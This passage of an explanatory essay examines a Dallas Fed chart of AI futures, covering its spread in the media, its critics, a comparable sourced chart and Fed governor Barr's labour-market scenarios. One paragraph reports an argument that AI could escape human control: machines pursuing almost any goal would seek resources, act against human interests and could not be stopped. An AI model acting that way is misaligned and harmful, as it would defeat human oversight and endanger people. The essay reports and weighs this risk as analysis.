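The case for spending on safety is more robust than the exact threshold. Even with θ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction and keep the abundance. The planner would accept such a large sacrifice because, at 30% annual growth, living on an eighth of one's income sets consumption back by only about seven years.

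### The evidence in December 2026

The evidence about what AI can do has changed greatly since Wynne and Derr wrote in June 2025, and "little empirical evidence" is no longer a fair description of the idea that machines can do advanced research. Moll and Imas, despite their doubts about growth, say that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, and point to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. A small example comes from growth theory itself. Aghion and colleagues argued that a singularity doesn't require full automation, but one step of their proof was wrong. In a note on his copy of the paper, Jones credits Trammell with finding the error and supplying a correct proof, and links to another proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which he calls "elegant".

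It remains fair for GDP. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 economic indicators, three of them from six tests Nordhaus proposed. In June 2026 the lab saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff". It rated seven indicators as neutral, including output and productivity growth, three as mild evidence and two as strong evidence. The two strong ones, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were continuing long upward trends. The lab's overall finding fits the small productivity effects economists have measured so far.

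However, normal GDP figures are only weak evidence against the red line. Growth in 2026 would be about 2.1% on the feedback path that reaches infinity in 2050, too close to the trend to tell apart.

GDP figures are even less informative about the purple line, extinction, and would give no useful warning of it. More capable AI makes both singularities more plausible, but extinction also requires machines to act against human interests and people to be unable to stop them. Growiec and Prettner argue that this could happen because competition pushes people to hand over decisions to machines, and a machine with almost any goal would seek resources. They have no track record from which to estimate a probability, so Wynne and Derr could reasonably leave extinction out of a growth forecast. In Jones's calculation, though, even a 1% risk would justify large spending to reduce it.

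## How the chart spread, and the arguments over it

Wynne and Derr published their article on 24 June 2025, and within four months people were sharing the chart on social media. An undated Aigazine page, online by 23 October 2025, reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had shared it and that someone called "Chubby" had highlighted it.

The Financial Times probably used the chart by February 2026. On 26 February, gentic.news' *FT's AI Risk Chart Sparks Debate* (2026) described an online debate about an FT chart with human extinction and abundance as its two outcomes, but didn't mention the Dallas Fed. Later, Moneywise reported that the FT had cited Wynne and Derr's chart, and Huxiu's *这可能是预测历史上最像三体的一幅图了* (2026) said that a chart that went viral from the FT had first appeared in their article. All three probably refer to the same FT chart.

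In an article on 9 May 2026, Moneywise called the chart "new", although it was more than ten months old. Moneywise also reported that Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank had recently built a note to clients around the chart. On 9 June, Huxiu republished a commentary from a WeChat account, with a notice that the views were the author's own. The headline translates roughly as "This may be the most *Three-Body*-like chart in the history of forecasting", a reference to Liu Cixin's novel about an alien threat to humanity.

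In *AI's productivity gains are years away*, published in Fortune on 8 July, Rogelberg (2026) reported that Reid had pointed to the chart when discussing government debt. Optimists hope that AI will make countries productive enough to grow out of their debts. Reid worries that if AI disappoints after so much investment, the debts will become even harder to sustain. Weak growth is the possibility that matters most to this argument, and Reid found that scenario missing from the chart.

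All the evidence for Clark's post, the FT's use of the chart and Reid's client note is second-hand. Aigazine and gentic.news are also weak sources, so the dates before May 2026 are less certain than the later ones.

### How the meaning changed

Two researchers produced the chart under a disclaimer. They gave the sketch little weight and describe no model behind either singularity line. Aigazine nevertheless says the Fed is "openly modeling both exponential growth and catastrophic decline". It argues that the lines must be a signal to prepare now, because the Federal Reserve "doesn't publish speculative fiction". It then suggests that chips, cloud computing and AI software could drive the next wave of growth, treating the chart as a reason to buy technology shares.

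Rogelberg writes that Reid pointed to "data" showing three outcomes for AI. "Data" is her word, not a quotation from Reid, and it applies only to the part of the chart up to 2024.

The chart has four lines, but there are only three futures in Rogelberg's and Huxiu's accounts and in Moneywise's headline. The orange trend line is usually the one missing, and it stands for the possibility that AI will matter about as much as electricity or computers did.

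Huxiu's commentary also interprets the purple line as a hint that extinction now belongs in macroeconomic risk assessment. That view can be defended, but Wynne and Derr do not argue for it.

### Ridicule, and what it gets right

Huxiu quotes an unnamed critic who mocked the chart for forecasting that we will become gods, become ashes, or earn an extra 0.2% a year. That is a fair criticism of the chart. Its outcomes range from zero to unlimited wealth, so almost nothing that happens by 2050 could prove it wrong. The criticism is less fair to the article, because Wynne and Derr favour the green line, which later data can contradict.

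Richey makes a more serious argument. He accepts the orange line and finds the green one reasonable, but calls the other two "stories with axes", without a model, regression or even spreadsheet behind them. He says people trust the Federal Reserve because it tests enthusiasm against evidence, and that when it charts a singularity, it makes Silicon Valley's hype more credible. He sees the same pressure on universities, law firms and city governments to describe their work as part of an AI transformation, and fears that belief in this transformation will turn into policy.

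Richey is right that no calculation supports the two lines. This criticism applies to the article as much as to the chart, as does the objection that GDP per capita is undefined once nobody is alive. But Wynne and Derr largely agree with him about which lines to take seriously. They call these two hypothetical and see little evidence for them, which his essay never mentions.

He also goes too far in calling the extreme lines "fan fiction". In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, according to Moneywise. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to extremely bad long-run outcomes such as human extinction, and 38% of respondents put it at 10% or more. These answers support Wynne and Derr's narrower claim that scientists in the field take extinction seriously, though they are opinions that nobody can check against past cases.

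Aigazine treated the Fed's name as proof that the scenarios were serious, which gives some support to Richey's point about authority. But Richey makes a similar mistake when he treats a blog post by two researchers as an admission by a central bank. He also gives no example of a policy that the chart has influenced.

Wynne and Derr could have foreseen part of the problem. They say that neither extreme deserves much weight, but only in the sixth paragraph after the chart, so screenshots of the chart omit it. A short warning beside the two lines would have appeared in those screenshots.

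Richey's remark that the economic data show no productivity boom needs updating, although Carollo and colleagues attribute little of the recent pickup to AI.

Huxiu's commentary defends the chart as honest. It argues that traditional economics has reached its limits and nobody can yet reliably predict what comes next, so a chart with absurdly different futures accurately reflects what economists know. It dismisses the line showing modest growth as a placebo for Wall Street and officials, and regards the two extremes as the real warning.

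Wynne and Derr choose a modest growth path. They don't say that economics has run out of answers, which is the conclusion Huxiu's article draws. Huxiu's argument works better as a reason to doubt their confidence in that path than as an account of what they meant.

Huxiu also cites the "productivity J-curve", which it credits to the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Companies that adopt a major technology first have to retrain staff and reorganise, which costs money and can lower measured productivity before the gains come. None of the chart's four lines has this shape, and the green line rises above trend from the start. If Huxiu is right that the economy is now at the bottom of the curve, a few disappointing years would be weak evidence about the economy in 2050.

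Neither the article's page nor any of this coverage includes a reply to critics from Wynne, Derr or the bank.

### A similar chart with its assumptions stated

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) plot several AI futures for world GDP per capita, including human extinction, and trace each one to a published source. They do not cite the Dallas Fed's chart. They argue that advanced AI is more dangerous when it is developed in an economy built around growth.

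Their fastest line comes from *Situational Awareness*, an essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner expects growth of 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. The next fastest comes from a paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines take over all work within 20 years. Two slower lines use estimates by Goldman Sachs and Daron Acemoglu. The extinction line draws on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

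The last column below follows from the growth rates that O'Neill and colleagues state.

| Line | Assumed growth in world GDP per capita | Income in 2050 (2024 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Historical trend | 2.07% a year | 1.7 |
| Modest growth | 2.19% a year from 2026 | 1.8 |
| Widespread adoption | About 2.75% a year from 2026 to 2035, then trend | 1.8 |
| Baseline AGI | Rises steadily to 18% a year by 2045, then stays there | About 16 |
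| Intelligence explosion | 15% in 2027, then 30% a year | About 500 |
| Human extinction | Follows baseline AGI until 2030, then falls to zero in 2031 | 0 |

O'Neill and colleagues explain the huge range of estimates mainly by whether a forecaster expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. The high estimates assume AGI that improves itself, while the low ones assume slow adoption and consider only models about as capable as GPT-4, which 2026 systems far exceed. The lines on the Dallas Fed chart differ for much the same reason, but a viewer can't tell that from the chart.

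Stating the assumptions also makes them easier to criticise. Acemoglu's estimate covers ten years, but the modest line, as described, continues the extra growth indefinitely. That puts income in 2050 about 3% above trend instead of 1.2%. The extinction line's shape comes from a remark by Yudkowsky that growth would stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. The remark contains no date, so O'Neill and colleagues chose 2031 themselves.

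This chart therefore addresses only part of Richey's complaint. It is based on a spreadsheet, but not on a model of how AI would produce any of these growth rates. Its extinction line is still a story, although readers can see where the story came from.

### Barr's three scenarios

When nobody knows the probabilities, people often plan by describing a few possible futures and working out what each would involve. Like Wynne and Derr at the Dallas Fed, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) has done this for AI. He used scenarios in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, a speech he gave in New York on 17 February, and in earlier speeches. Unlike theirs, his scenarios explain what causes each outcome and what happens to workers.

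In the first, businesses adopt AI gradually. Productivity grows at least as fast as it did in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Some occupations disappear and others emerge, and unemployment may rise for a while because workers lack the right skills. Many retrain, and real wages rise.

The second is a "jobless boom", in which AI agents replace many professional and service workers, while robots and self-driving vehicles take over much of manufacturing and transport. New companies built around AI drive out older ones. Layoffs rise sharply, and a large share of the population becomes "essentially unemployable". The economy is much richer, but without a new safety net the gains could go mainly to a small group of owners and AI stars.

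In the third scenario, progress stalls because developers run short of training data, electricity or capital. AI may still become as common as email or search engines, but its boost to productivity is small and fades. The main danger is then to finance rather than jobs, since investors would have paid for more data centres than anyone needs. Barr compares this to the overbuilding of American railways in the late 19th century and of fibre-optic networks in the early 2000s.

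Barr thinks the evidence so far fits gradual adoption best, though it doesn't rule out the more extreme outcomes. In a December 2025 Census Bureau survey, 17% of US businesses reported using AI. One study of payroll records found that employment fell among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, relative to experienced colleagues and to young workers in other fields. Barr sees no substantial effect yet on total employment.

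Barr's gradual scenario is more optimistic than the green line. He cites an estimate that AI could add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labour and capital combined. The top of that range would match what information technology contributed in the late 1990s. Total factor productivity is not the same as output per hour, but Wynne and Derr's 0.3 is clearly at the cautious end of what Barr considers ordinary.

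GDP per capita is an average, so a jobless boom would look like a success on the Dallas Fed's chart even if many people lost their income. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive guide to the Anthropic Institute's growth scenarios, describes lower wages and worse job prospects for knowledge workers in the scenarios with the fastest growth.

Barr's approach is also useful to a central bank. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, unemployment could stay high even in a healthy economy, and interest-rate cuts would not solve the problem. Officials might struggle to distinguish this change from an ordinary downturn as it happened. The extinction scenario offers no comparable guidance on interest rates, which supports Richey's doubts about including it in a Fed publication.

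The most alarming scenario made the headlines despite careful explanation. In *Fed governor lays out 3 AI scenarios*, Gioino (2026) covered Barr's speech for Fortune under a headline about the "giant population of 'unemployable' workers". But Barr had described that outcome himself, and the article opened by suggesting that the end may not be near after all.
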